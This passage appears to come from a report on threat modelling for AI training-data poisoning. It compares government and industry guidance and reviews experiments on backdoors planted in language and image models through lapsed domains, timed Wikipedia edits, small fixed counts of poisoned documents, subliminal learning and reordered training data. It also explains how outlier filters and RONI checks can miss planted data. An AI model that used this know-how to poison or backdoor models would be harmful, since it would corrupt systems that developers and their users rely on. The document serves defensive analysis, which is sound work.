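Government agencies began to fill the gap in May 2025, when they released NSA-led joint guidance on AI data security. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

The guidance begins with ten general practices, such as recording provenance, encrypting data and having each person sign the changes they make. It then describes risks in three areas (the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift) and gives countermeasures for each risk. The tenth practice is to keep assessing risk, and here the NSA refers readers to two frameworks from the US standards institute NIST. The guidance misprints the number of the first, the Risk Management Framework, as "800-3r2" instead of SP 800-37.

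The NSA deals with web data in much more detail than ETSI did, and gives different advice for three kinds of dataset:

- For a curated list of addresses, the main danger is split-view poisoning through lapsed domains. Curators should publish a hash of each item and revisit the addresses periodically, and users should discard any download that fails the check.
- For a snapshot of a site such as Wikipedia, the danger is frontrunning. The site should take its snapshots in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for somebody to review them.
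- A raw web crawl has no trusted curator and no original version to hash. Developers could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Organisations that can't afford to check such data should not use it for now.

The marketplace's analyst could use this list and still miss the planted picture. The marketplace downloads from a curated list, and the advice under that heading mostly concerns pictures that have changed since the curator added them, but the fireworks dealer's picture never changes. The heading on web crawls fits best because the maintainers found the picture by crawling the web, but the marketplace doesn't crawl the web itself. Only the more general advice, that curators should certify their data and users should verify it before accepting it, clearly applies to the marketplace.

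The guidance has no scale for likelihood, and the closest substitute is the price of an attack. According to the NSA, about $1,000 is often enough to buy effective control over part of a curated dataset, and in some cases $60 is enough, so people with few resources could carry out the attack. TVRA has no factor for money, but an analyst can account for the low price indirectly by using it to justify low scores for expertise and equipment.

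The older documents, from ETSI and from Mauri and Damiani, tie manipulation or integrity to a lack of authorisation, which excludes the volunteer's doctored picture. The NSA's guidance covers that case by adopting the US intelligence community's definition, under which integrity is the degree to which people can trust data because of where it came from and how others handled it. A picture from an unknown uploader therefore has low integrity even if nobody broke a rule.

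The NSA's advice on telling an attack from data drift is weaker. Drift is the gradual change in a model's inputs after deployment, as when new kinds of fireworks appear on the market. The NSA advises that slow changes in performance are more likely to indicate drift, and abrupt ones an attack. This may be right as a rule about probabilities, but an analyst who relied on it would probably underrate two kinds of attack. A patient attacker could exploit the rule by making changes slowly, and ETSI had already warned in 2021 of attackers who gradually shift the boundary between data a filter accepts and data it rejects. A backdoor may cause no change at all until somebody presents the trigger.

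The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with agencies from seven other countries, published guidance on AI and machine-learning supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The guidance covers models, software and hardware as well as data. Each risk comes with a key question, such as how an organisation ensures that nobody has tampered with its training data. This format suits buyers, who can put the questions to suppliers.

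In the guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre also points out that a hash or signature verifies data only against its source and does not reveal changes made before publication. An analyst who had read this would be much less likely to put the lapsed domain and the planted picture in one entry and mark both as solved.

The Centre tells organisations to set priorities using their own risk assessment. It recommends threat modelling but does not explain how to do it, so an analyst would need a method such as STRIDE to find threats and one such as TVRA to rate them.

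### An industry group's threat tables

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) is the longest of the recent documents. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the technical standards organisation OASIS. Its tables have columns for threat, description, mitigation and impact, but not likelihood. The impacts are phrases such as "model misbehavior", which an analyst can't multiply or rank.

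The text around the tables includes several threats that the other documents treat briefly or leave out. Human reviewers who clean and label data may introduce errors on purpose. People may post false material on public websites, expecting AI developers' crawlers to collect it. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that some writers and artists do this to stop developers from training on their copyrighted work. This matters for TVRA's ratings of motivation, because an analyst who considered only criminals and competitors would miss these writers and artists.

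The most original entry concerns mixture weights, the settings that determine how much of the training data comes from each source. In the Coalition's example, a language model gets 80% of its text from highly trusted sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An intruder who can change these settings can increase a poisoned source's influence on the model.

Suppose forums supply 5% of the training text, and 1% of the forum text is poisoned. Poisoned text then makes up 0.05% of the training text. If an intruder changes the weights that set each source's share so that forums supply 20%, the poisoned portion rises to 0.2%. This doesn't change any files, so they all still match their hashes. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends a cryptographic record of the weights themselves. In TVRA, the analyst would have to list the weights as a separate logical asset, because an inventory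 of only datasets and servers would omit them.

The tables are cruder than the text. In the table for building models, a single row on data poisoning defines it as the "deliberate modification of training data" and recommends provenance records, access controls and integrity checks. If the marketplace's analyst copied this table, that one row would have to cover all three of the dealer's attacks. Access controls would hinder the password thief, and integrity checks would catch the new picture on the lapsed domain. A provenance record would show that the planted picture came from an open photo site, but somebody would still have to decide not to trust that site. The row would look complete because it has a countermeasure for each attack the analyst is likely to think of first.

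### Attack taxonomies, minimum requirements and the AI Act

NIST maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. The Australian Cyber Security Centre has linked the risks in its guidance to both, which gives some idea of how finely each divides the subject. Data poisoning corresponds to five NIST entries and the exposure of training data to six, while the whole guidance corresponds to one ATLAS heading, AI Supply Chain Compromise.

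Low-quality or biased data has no corresponding NIST entry because the Centre does not count it as an intentional attack. A taxonomy of attacks therefore omits honest mistakes by annotators who misunderstand their instructions, as TVRA does.

Only one of these documents, by the Coalition for Secure AI, directly compares frameworks, and it does so in a short passage. The passage covers ATLAS, Google's Secure AI Framework, Microsoft's "bug bar" (a scheme for classifying AI security flaws) and the AI Exchange from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The Coalition concludes that these frameworks typically concentrate on attacks against finished models and pay too little attention to problems that enter during development. It identifies gaps in their coverage of model provenance, cryptographic integrity checks and pre-trained models from untrusted sources.

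The criticism is plausible but hard to check. The Coalition does not explain how it compared the frameworks or count the threats in each, and the published version has an unfilled placeholder where a link to further material should be. The Australian mapping shows that ATLAS has at least a heading for supply-chain compromise, so the complaint about ATLAS must be about the depth of its coverage.

Other documents set minimum requirements that an organisation can claim to comply with. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a 15-page specification organised by principles, which include securing the supply chain (Principle 7) and documenting data, models and prompts (Principle 8). ETSI then drafted a European Standard version, EN 304 223, which came out in December 2025 according to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*. Slovenia's edition is dated 2026.

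arc42, a site about software quality, notes that the standard treats data poisoning as a risk that traditional software does not have. This is a considerable change from 2021, when ETSI could find no standard on the subject. But a baseline is a list of controls for everyone, and it can't tell the carmaker whether its contractor or its photo site deserves the next month's work.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) goes further by legally requiring high-risk AI systems to have technical measures against attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, these must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data ("data poisoning"). The article leaves the choice of measures to the provider and contains no scale for rating how likely an attack is. Whether a system is legally high-risk depends on its purpose, and the marketplace's photo classifier would probably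 fall outside the category, although a dealer could poison it as easily as any other classifier. ETSI (2025) has compared the Act with its own work plan to look for gaps.

### Six threats in four documents

The table below compares the passages on data and training in the four documents that deal specifically with AI data or AI supply chains. "Yes" means the document describes the threat as a danger to training. "Partly" means it covers only a related problem or a relevant control. Some entries are matters of judgement.

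| | ETSI (2021) | NSA | Coalition for Secure AI | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | review with general principles | risks and controls | threats, controls and impacts | risks and controls |
| Likelihood scale | no | no, refers to NIST | no | no, left to each organisation |
| Altered storage | yes | yes | yes | partly: tampering in general |
| Planted web content | partly: untrusted sources | yes | yes | partly: data compromised at source |
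| Dishonest labelling | yes | partly: signed changes | yes | partly: inaccurate labels as a quality problem |
| Synthetic data from another model | yes | partly: compromised models | partly: provenance of models | partly: bias |
| User feedback | yes | yes | partly: privacy | partly: continuous learning |
| Data order | yes | no | partly: mixture weights | no |

The oldest document, ETSI's from 2021, has the most complete column. It includes reordering, which the NSA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre left out four years later. They may have decided that an attacker who can control the order of training has already broken into the training system and has easier attacks available. But neither gives a reason, so an analyst who used only the newer guidance would have no prompt to consider reordering.

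The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises developers to prefer real data because generated data can be biased, but it also recommends synthetic data as a substitute for sensitive records. Neither recommendation addresses the threat of an attacker who has compromised the model that generates the data. The NSA comes closer to addressing this threat, warning that a third-party model trained on web data can affect another model that developers train with its help.

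A keyword search would produce a misleading table. One of the Coalition's tables has a row for "feedback", but it covers the risk that users' comments may contain personal information, not the risk that users may teach the model something false. The NSA's advice to randomise snapshots uses the word "order" for the sequence in which a program copies Wikipedia articles, not the sequence in which a model sees them.

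Adding up the "yes" entries would also be a poor way to choose a document. ETSI would score five and the Australian Cyber Security Centre none, yet the Australian document has the clear warning about hashes. The totals also depend on which rows are included. A row for lapsed domains would raise the NSA's score, because it describes that attack in detail, but not the score of ETSI's 2021 report, which doesn't mention it. For an analysis, it makes more sense to use ETSI's list of sources to draw the boundary, the NSA's advice for anything from the web, and the Coalition's discussion of mixture weights for the training system.

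### Coverage and protection

A "yes" in the table means only that a document mentions the threat. Tests are needed to show whether the recommended controls work, but the documents themselves already contain several reasons not to assume that coverage means protection.

Many of the recommendations don't define what counts as compliance. The NSA tells users to verify "as much as possible" that a dataset is free of malicious material. It acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and describes the work as a best-effort task. But TVRA requirements must be testable, and a team that looked at only ten pictures could claim to have done its best. An analyst would have to turn the advice into rules that a team can be shown to have met or broken, such as a rule that two people must inspect every picture from a new source.

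Agreement between documents is also weaker evidence than it looks. The NSA and the Australian, British and New Zealand agencies signed both the May and the October guidance. The NSA's account of split-view poisoning and frontrunning relies on 2023 research that anyone else writing about web data would probably use too. When several documents recommend hashes and provenance records, this may reflect shared authors and sources more than independent findings.

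Claims about likelihood can become stronger as they pass from one document to another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre states that "joint reporting on AI data security" has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The wording suggests that this refers to the NSA's guidance, in which the NSA asserts that malicious actors use data poisoning but describes no incident. If so, "confirmed" is too strong, and both documents rest on the same unsupported statement. Their agreement would then not be a reason to raise the threat level.

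The NSA recommends that users strongly consider asking dataset and model suppliers to certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. A supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could truthfully sign such a certificate, because it would know of none. An analyst would need to find out what the supplier checked and how before lowering the estimated likelihood of an attack because of the certificate.

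## What poisoning experiments show about the ratings

The marketplace calculation left practical questions open, such as whether suitable domains are for sale and whether a model would learn anything from a hundred pictures of fireworks. An analyst without evidence has to guess the answers, and TVRA's tables then convert the guesses into a risk class. Researchers have since carried out many poisoning attacks on their own models, and the results support some of the ratings and contradict others.

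### The price of a small share of the data

Carlini and colleagues checked every domain name in ten public image datasets to find out how much of the data someone could control by buying expired domains. They counted a domain only if it had expired and a registrar was offering it for sale. In each dataset, less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images. For $1,000, a buyer could control at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 face dataset. New datasets were also exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

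An attacker who owns these domains can poison a dataset only if people still download the lists, so the researchers bought six domains from each list and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on those domains. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

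They then simulated the attack on a local copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures. They replaced 1,000 pictures on domains that together cost no more than $1,000, left the captions unchanged and trained an image model on the result. In one version, they tried to make the model assign a particular picture to a wrong category, which worked 60% of the time. In another, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter classify a harmless picture as obscene, which worked more than 90% of the time.

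These results support the low scores for the lapsed domain in the marketplace calculation. An analyst using STRIDE would also have caught the attack if they had applied its spoofing question to web addresses as well as to people.

Edits timed to enter a Wikipedia snapshot are easier to misrate. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of Wikipedia's records and made no edits of their own. Volunteers reversed about half of the bad edits within five minutes, but about 32% lasted more than an hour, and the average bad edit lasted 2.5 hours. The researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the snapshot. The edit fails if it comes after the snapshot or if a volunteer reverses it before then. Allowing for both, they calculated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2%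 and the highest was 25.3%.

The real figures would probably be lower, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, and because the researchers chose the best timing with hindsight. On the other hand, they assumed only one attempt per article.

In TVRA, the likelihood of this attack depends on the opportunity factor. The attack needs less than a day of access, so "easy" (1 point) is the natural rating. The typical time to revert vandalism is a poor guide because the attacker needs only some of the edits to survive. An analyst who has heard that volunteers remove vandalism within minutes might still decide that the window is too short for the attack to succeed, which would make the rating "none" and lower the likelihood to 1.

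### A fixed number or a fixed share

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests an assumption analysts often make, that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of a language model's training data. Under that assumption, larger training sets are harder to poison, so the developers of the largest models are the safest. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

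The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters), normally on about 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

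The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The table compares this result with two assumptions about the poisoned share. The first applies the 0.0035% that worked for the smallest model to the larger models. The second uses 0.1%, which earlier research assumed an attacker could control.

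| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents at a fixed count | Documents at 0.0035% | Documents at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 830 | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 250 | 2,900 | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 5,400 | 154,800 |

The assumption an analyst chooses can change the risk class. Suppose an attacker can get 50 documents a day onto websites that the developers of the largest model will collect. This rate is invented. The other ratings are the same as for the picture planted in the marketplace: 4 points for everything except time, a moderate threat level and an impact of 2.

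| Assumption | Documents | Time needed | Time points | Attack potential | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | 250 | 5 days | 1 | 5, basic | 3 × 2 = 6, critical |
| 0.0035% of tokens | 5,400 | 108 days | 13 | 17, moderate | 2 × 2 = 4, major |
| 0.1% of tokens | 154,800 | over 8 years | 19 | 23, high | 1 × 2 = 2, minor |

TVRA has no factor for the quantity of data, so the assumption about quantity enters through the time score, where later readers of the form may not notice it. A larger training set also gives an attacker more places to put poisoned documents, so if the number needed stays the same, the attack becomes easier as the set grows.

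The finding also weakens Marchal and colleagues' case for ranking a malicious storage platform above a malicious data source, since a source that contributes only a few hundred documents may control enough data to poison a model.

Further experiments made it less likely that the result was limited to gibberish. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. Putting many poisoned samples in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then had fewer steps in which to learn the behaviour.

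The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In these experiments, the backdoor made a chat model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

The picture experiment by Carlini and colleagues is consistent with a fixed count. Altering 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M was enough to succeed in most attempts, whereas the 0.01% that earlier attacks often needed would have been 40,000 pictures. The experiment isn't a proper test of the fixed count, though, because the researchers report results only for 1,000 pictures.

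The figure of 250 should not be used as a general threshold. Producing gibberish, switching language and complying with a forbidden request are simple behaviours, and the team chose the first two partly because they are easy to measure during training. A backdoor that makes a model carry out a complicated task in particular circumstances may need more examples. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not continue far beyond that size. The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, so they didn't test whether a developer's filters would have removed them.

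The evidence on the fireworks dealer is mixed. A hundred poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor in a language model, while a thousand poisoned pictures usually succeeded with an image model. Neither experiment tested a hundred pictures in a list of a million.

### Harm that ordinary tests don't register

An attacker who only wants a model to repeat something false doesn't need a backdoor trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied this kind of attack with medical misinformation. They worked with the Pile, a large text collection that includes medical research papers and that language-model developers commonly use.

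In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false statements about vaccines. They used 2,000 articles generated with AI for $5, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the model's scores did not change on standard language benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. Even a test of medical knowledge could miss such damage if it had no questions on the subject the attacker chose.

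None of TVRA's five difficulty factors covers the chance that somebody will notice an attack. The impact score could reflect it, since a fault that escapes the tests does harm for longer. But an analyst who takes an unchanged benchmark score as evidence that nothing serious has happened will probably set the impact too low. ETSI asks for testable requirements, and a requirement that each new model score as well as the last would be testable, but the poisoned model would meet it. STRIDE's tampering question covers the replacement of text inside a stored collection, though not the publication of false articles on the open web. Microsoft's question about how engineers would know that their data was poisoned fits this case better than anything in TVRA's scoring.

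The $5 price is another reason to doubt ETSI's rule that attackers who use machine learning have bespoke equipment. Read literally, the rule covers someone who uses a commercial text generator to write false articles. If that attack were otherwise rated like the planted picture, the rule would raise it from 8 points to 15 and lower its risk from 6 to 4.

Alber and colleagues scaled their result in proportion to the amount of training text. According to a passage reproduced in Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, they estimated that a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as much text, would need 40,000 articles instead of 2,000. If the fixed count applied, 2,000 would still be enough.

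The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different kinds of behaviour. A trigger phrase is presumably very rare in clean text, so little else in the training set teaches the model what should follow it. Vaccines are a common subject, with Kowatek giving an average of well over 200,000 mentions for each medical topic in the study, and most of the accurate mentions presumably counteract the false articles. If so, an attacker might need more false articles as the amount of clean text grows. An experiment could settle this by holding the number of false articles constant while increasing the amount of accurate text. Until then, an analyst should be wary of applying the 250-document result to general misinformation. Even 40,000 articles would have cost less than $100 to generate, however, so the harder part for an attacker is getting them into the training set.

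### Number lists that pass on a preference

A careful reader could find something to object to in poisoned pictures and articles. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case where the data looks entirely innocent, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and examines when it works.

The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and then ask it only to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second copy of the same original model, the student, on 10,000 of these lists. In some cases, the student names the teacher's animal as its favourite far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

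Carmakers and marketplaces may also train on material generated by other models, so this could affect a data supply chain. A buyer who inspected such lists one by one would find only numbers. Every file could match its hash, and a signature would correctly identify the supplier.

The effect is fragile, though. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned their students with LoRA, a common way of saving memory. It leaves the original table of parameters *W*₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

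*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are two narrow tables of numbers, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be. For many of the animals, the preference transferred most strongly at a middling rank and only weakly at very low or very high ones. The transfer disappeared when the researchers adjusted all the parameters without LoRA. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1, a model from a different developer.

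The result also depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. Before training, the Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. A student trained and tested with Qwen's usual system prompt reached 50.4% at the best rank. When tested with an empty system prompt, the same student named the wolf only 12.9% of the time.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That makes accidental transfer less worrying, but the effect depends on the prompt, so a tester could miss it. If a developer tests the student with one prompt and deploys it with another, the preference may appear only after deployment, like a backdoor with a very common trigger. The conclusion is also better supported for open models than for commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models,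 and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) looked for the part of the data that carries the preference, using Pythia models with only 160 million parameters. The researchers replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random from the numbers the teacher tended to start its answers with. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect, depending on the preference and the version of the model. Much of the signal therefore lies in how often each number occurs across the whole dataset, and no single list has to look suspicious.

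Testing the student for the teacher's own preference may not be enough either, even when the buyer knows exactly what that preference is. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures whether a teacher's trait raises the probability of different answers in the student, and finds that related traits can increase as well.

An analyst using STRIDE would probably draw the supplier of the lists as an external entity, and so ask only about spoofing and repudiation. Those questions are unlikely to reveal the threat, because the supplier is genuine and may readily admit to having made the lists. Asking about tampering is unlikely to help either, because nobody has altered anything. An analyst who follows ETSI's advice to look at the whole supply chain, including the people who trained the generating model, is more likely to find the threat.

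The knowledge factor would matter most in TVRA's scoring. An attacker would have to know which model the victim starts from, and preferably also the victim's fine-tuning method and system prompt. This factor could score 7 points if the victim keeps these details secret, but scores 0 if the victim publishes them. TVRA has no factor for the chance that an attack fails to take effect, so it would probably overrate the risk to a developer who fine-tunes all the model's parameters.

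The experiments don't establish how much harm such data could do. Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also relies on questions about preferences. It uses LoRA at a low rank, so it can't show whether the effect occurs with other kinds of fine-tuning. A supplier could also pass on a trait without knowing that its model had one, and TVRA would not score that because nobody has carried out an attack.

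### The same pictures in a different order

The order of training examples can change a model's behaviour, even if every example is genuine and correctly labelled, because the program adjusts the parameters after each small batch. The order is supposed to be random, but developers rarely check that it is.

The reason order matters shows up with only two batches. Let θ stand for the parameters at the start, η for the size of each adjustment, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ for the direction in which each batch would increase the error. If batch 1 comes first, the parameters afterwards are approximately

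θ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂) + η²*H*₂*g*₁

where *H*₂ describes how *g*₂ changes as the parameters move. The middle term is the same in either order. The last term exists because the program calculates the second adjustment after it has already made the first, and if batch 2 came first, this term would be η²*H*₁*g*₂ instead. The difference is tiny for one pair of batches, but an attacker who controls thousands of them can make it accumulate.

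Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, tested data ordering attacks on two datasets of small images and one of news texts. Changing only the order of whole batches reduced accuracy on one image dataset from about 90% to 78% but barely affected the news model. When they also regrouped the images between batches, the best accuracy was around 30% or less, and the models reached it only in the first epoch, while the attack was still being prepared.

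Any ordinary test would reveal such a drop, so a backdoor would be more useful to a patient attacker. To plant one, the researchers filled some batches with unaltered pictures whose combined effect on the parameters resembled that of pictures overlaid with a flag-like trigger pattern. An attacker with access to the model made it give the chosen answer for 91% of the test pictures that carried the pattern, compared with at most 68% without that access. Conventional poisoning with altered pictures achieved over 99%. Accuracy on normal pictures hardly changed.

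The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. A pattern of white lines worked for only 34% of pictures at best, compared with about 11% for an unattacked model. To plant the backdoor, the attacker also had to repeat some pictures and omit others, not just reorder them. An engineer who logged how often the program used each picture might notice this, but a hash check would not detect it.

TVRA's catalogue lists reordering as a form of manipulation, so an analyst using it would find this threat. An analyst using STRIDE would find it too if they asked the tampering question about the flow of data from the store to the training program. But that flow often stays inside a trust boundary, and an analyst who excluded such flows, as the healthcare case study did, would then not ask that question.

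The attacker needs code inside the operating system, the storage software or the training program. Plausible TVRA ratings would be a month of work (4), an expert (6), restricted knowledge (3), moderate opportunity (4) and, for the substitute model used to choose the pictures, bespoke equipment (7). The sum is 24, in the high band, and the marketplace's usual threat level and impact would give a risk of 2. That seems about right as long as the same intruder could overwrite the pictures instead. Once the marketplace checks hashes just before training, overwriting stops working and reordering becomes more attractive. An analyst who doesn't repeat the analysis after adding the hash check would miss this change.

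### Whether later training removes the damage

Developers often continue to train a model after its first version, and clean data might gradually remove the effect of the poison. Souly and colleagues tested this with the backdoor that switched Pythia from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and it slowly weakened.

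How quickly the backdoor lost its effect during clean training depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. One version weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three such comparisons and declined to draw a rule from them. An analyst therefore can't use a backdoor's strength soon after clean training begins to predict how long it will last.

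Developing a chatbot normally also includes post-training, which teaches the model to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive it, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In one earlier study, gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after the initial training, so the result may not apply to poisoned web text.

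Disruption caused by reordering training data can also last. In one experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker controlled the order only in the tenth epoch. Training then continued normally, but accuracy was still 3% lower at the hundredth epoch.

TVRA covers recovery mainly under impact, which has no separate entry for how long the harm lasts. An analyst who assumes that the next round of training will repair the model could choose an impact of 1 where 2 would be more realistic. The override rule, however, includes the time needed to replace a failed protection. For a poisoned model, a cautious analyst would assume that this means retraining on data collected before the attack, since the evidence doesn't show how much additional clean training would be enough. If the marketplace retrained on the same list of addresses, it might download the dealer's pictures again.

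### How often anybody tries

In all of these experiments, the researchers had already decided to attack. An analyst can use their results to estimate how often an attempt succeeds under certain conditions, but not how many fireworks dealers would think of making one. In TVRA's terms, the results help in rating attack potential but provide almost no evidence about motivation.

The likelihood table partly hides this gap, because even a negligible threat level gives an attack in the basic band a score of 2. If a new experiment shows that an attack is easier than people thought, its likelihood score can rise even if nobody has attempted it outside a laboratory. The higher score may be reasonable caution about a public technique, but it isn't evidence that attacks are common.

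Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of poisoning by searching two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In the smaller dataset, they found one suspicious domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022, too many to examine individually, so they checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. They could not have found a picture that an attacker had planted before the snapshot, because neither the picture nor the owner of its domain would have had to change.

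## Tests of the countermeasures that an analysis selects

When an analyst adds a countermeasure to a TVRA, a score goes down on the assumption that the countermeasure works. For training data, this assumption is sound for some countermeasures against some attacks and badly wrong for others.

### Hashes, signatures and hash trees

Suppose the marketplace's dataset had only four pictures, A, B, C and D. The maintainers compute a hash of each picture, written H(A) and so on, and then hash these hashes in pairs:

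left = H(H(A), H(B))

right = H(H(C), H(D))

root = H(left, right)

This structure is called a hash tree. The maintainers sign the root with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. ETSI suggests signing only the root to save storage and computing time.

To check picture C, the marketplace computes H(C) from its own copy, combines it with the maintainers' values for H(D) and left, and compares the result with the signed root, without needing the other pictures. For a million pictures, each check needs 20 of the maintainers' hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If somebody has overwritten C, left still matches but right and root don't, which narrows the search. The maintainers could also give each photo site its own branch, so that a mismatch would show which site's pictures had changed.

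An intruder who replaces C can compute a new root but can't sign it without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that the files match the ones that someone with the key signed. Like a plain hash check, the signature doesn't detect pictures planted before the snapshot or changes to the training order.

The chance that a spot check misses tampering depends on how many training steps the attacker changes. Suppose training takes 10,000 steps, the attacker tampers with 10 of them, and the checker repeats a random 5%. The chance of missing all 10 is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If the checker repeats half the steps, it falls to 0.1%, but an attacker who needs to change only one step would still escape half the time. Spot checks are therefore more useful against backdoors that need many altered steps. Souly and colleagues found that packing poisoned samples into fewer steps made their attack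 less efficient.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

A provenance record for one of the marketplace's pictures might give its web address, the account that uploaded it, the date, the source of the caption and any later changes. A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For a dataset, it would name the sources and their versions, the labelling contractor, and any models that generated data or labels.

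Neither document prevents poisoning. They are most useful after somebody discovers a bad source and needs to know which pictures came from it and which models trained on them. How well this works depends on how complete the records are. If the fireworks dealer planted 100 pictures and the uploader's account is on record for only 80 of them, deleting every picture recorded under the dealer's accounts leaves 20 behind.

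An average for the whole dataset can be misleading, because records are likely to be best for pictures from paid suppliers and worst for those from open sites, where the dealer is active. An analyst could take 200 random pictures from each source and try to trace each one to its uploader. If the analyst can trace 160, the traceable share of all pictures from that source is probably between 74% and 86%.

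Records can also help engineers find poisoned data before training. ETSI describes a method in which engineers divide the data by source, compare the parts and discard everything from any source that looks anomalous. A photo site with 50,000 genuine pictures and 100 planted ones would probably look normal. If the engineers divide the data by uploader, an account whose "candle" pictures all show fireworks should stand out, although the dealer could spread the pictures over many accounts. Dividing by uploader also requires more detailed records.

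### Two filters and what gets through them

Outlier removal discards items that look unlike the rest. A simple version for the marketplace's candles would work as follows:

1. Staff collect some candle pictures that they trust.
2. A program turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its appearance.
3. The program averages these lists to find the centre of the group.
4. It measures how far each new picture captioned as a candle is from the centre.
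5. It discards the pictures that are farthest away.

Suppose there are 10,000 new candle pictures, including the dealer's 100, and the filter discards the 1% farthest from the centre of the trusted group. If the dealer uploaded pictures of rockets against a night sky, the filter might catch nearly all of them. If the dealer chose sparklers on birthday cakes, which look much like candles, the filter might discard one planted picture and 99 genuine ones. If staff later add accepted pictures to the trusted group, its centre moves towards the sparklers, and the dealer's pictures next year can look a little more like fireworks and still be accepted.

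Rejection on negative impact (RONI) judges an item by its effect on the model rather than its appearance. Engineers train a model on trusted data and measure its accuracy on a fixed test set. For each new item, they add it to the training data, train again and measure again. They reject the item if accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

Suppose the model gets 9,200 of 10,000 test pictures right, and the engineers reject anything that lowers that number by more than 10. Only four test pictures show the kind of firework that the dealer sells, so the planted picture would pass even if the model got all four wrong. A single picture probably wouldn't change any of the answers anyway. A backdoor is harder still to catch, since the test set is unlikely to contain its trigger. If the dealer's false captions have also got into the test set, planted pictures could even raise the measured accuracy.

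RONI is better suited to indiscriminate poisoning, where each bad item does widespread damage. It is also slow, since testing a million pictures separately would take nearly two years at one minute per training run. Testing them in batches would be quicker, but the engineers would have to discard any batch that failed or search it for the bad pictures.

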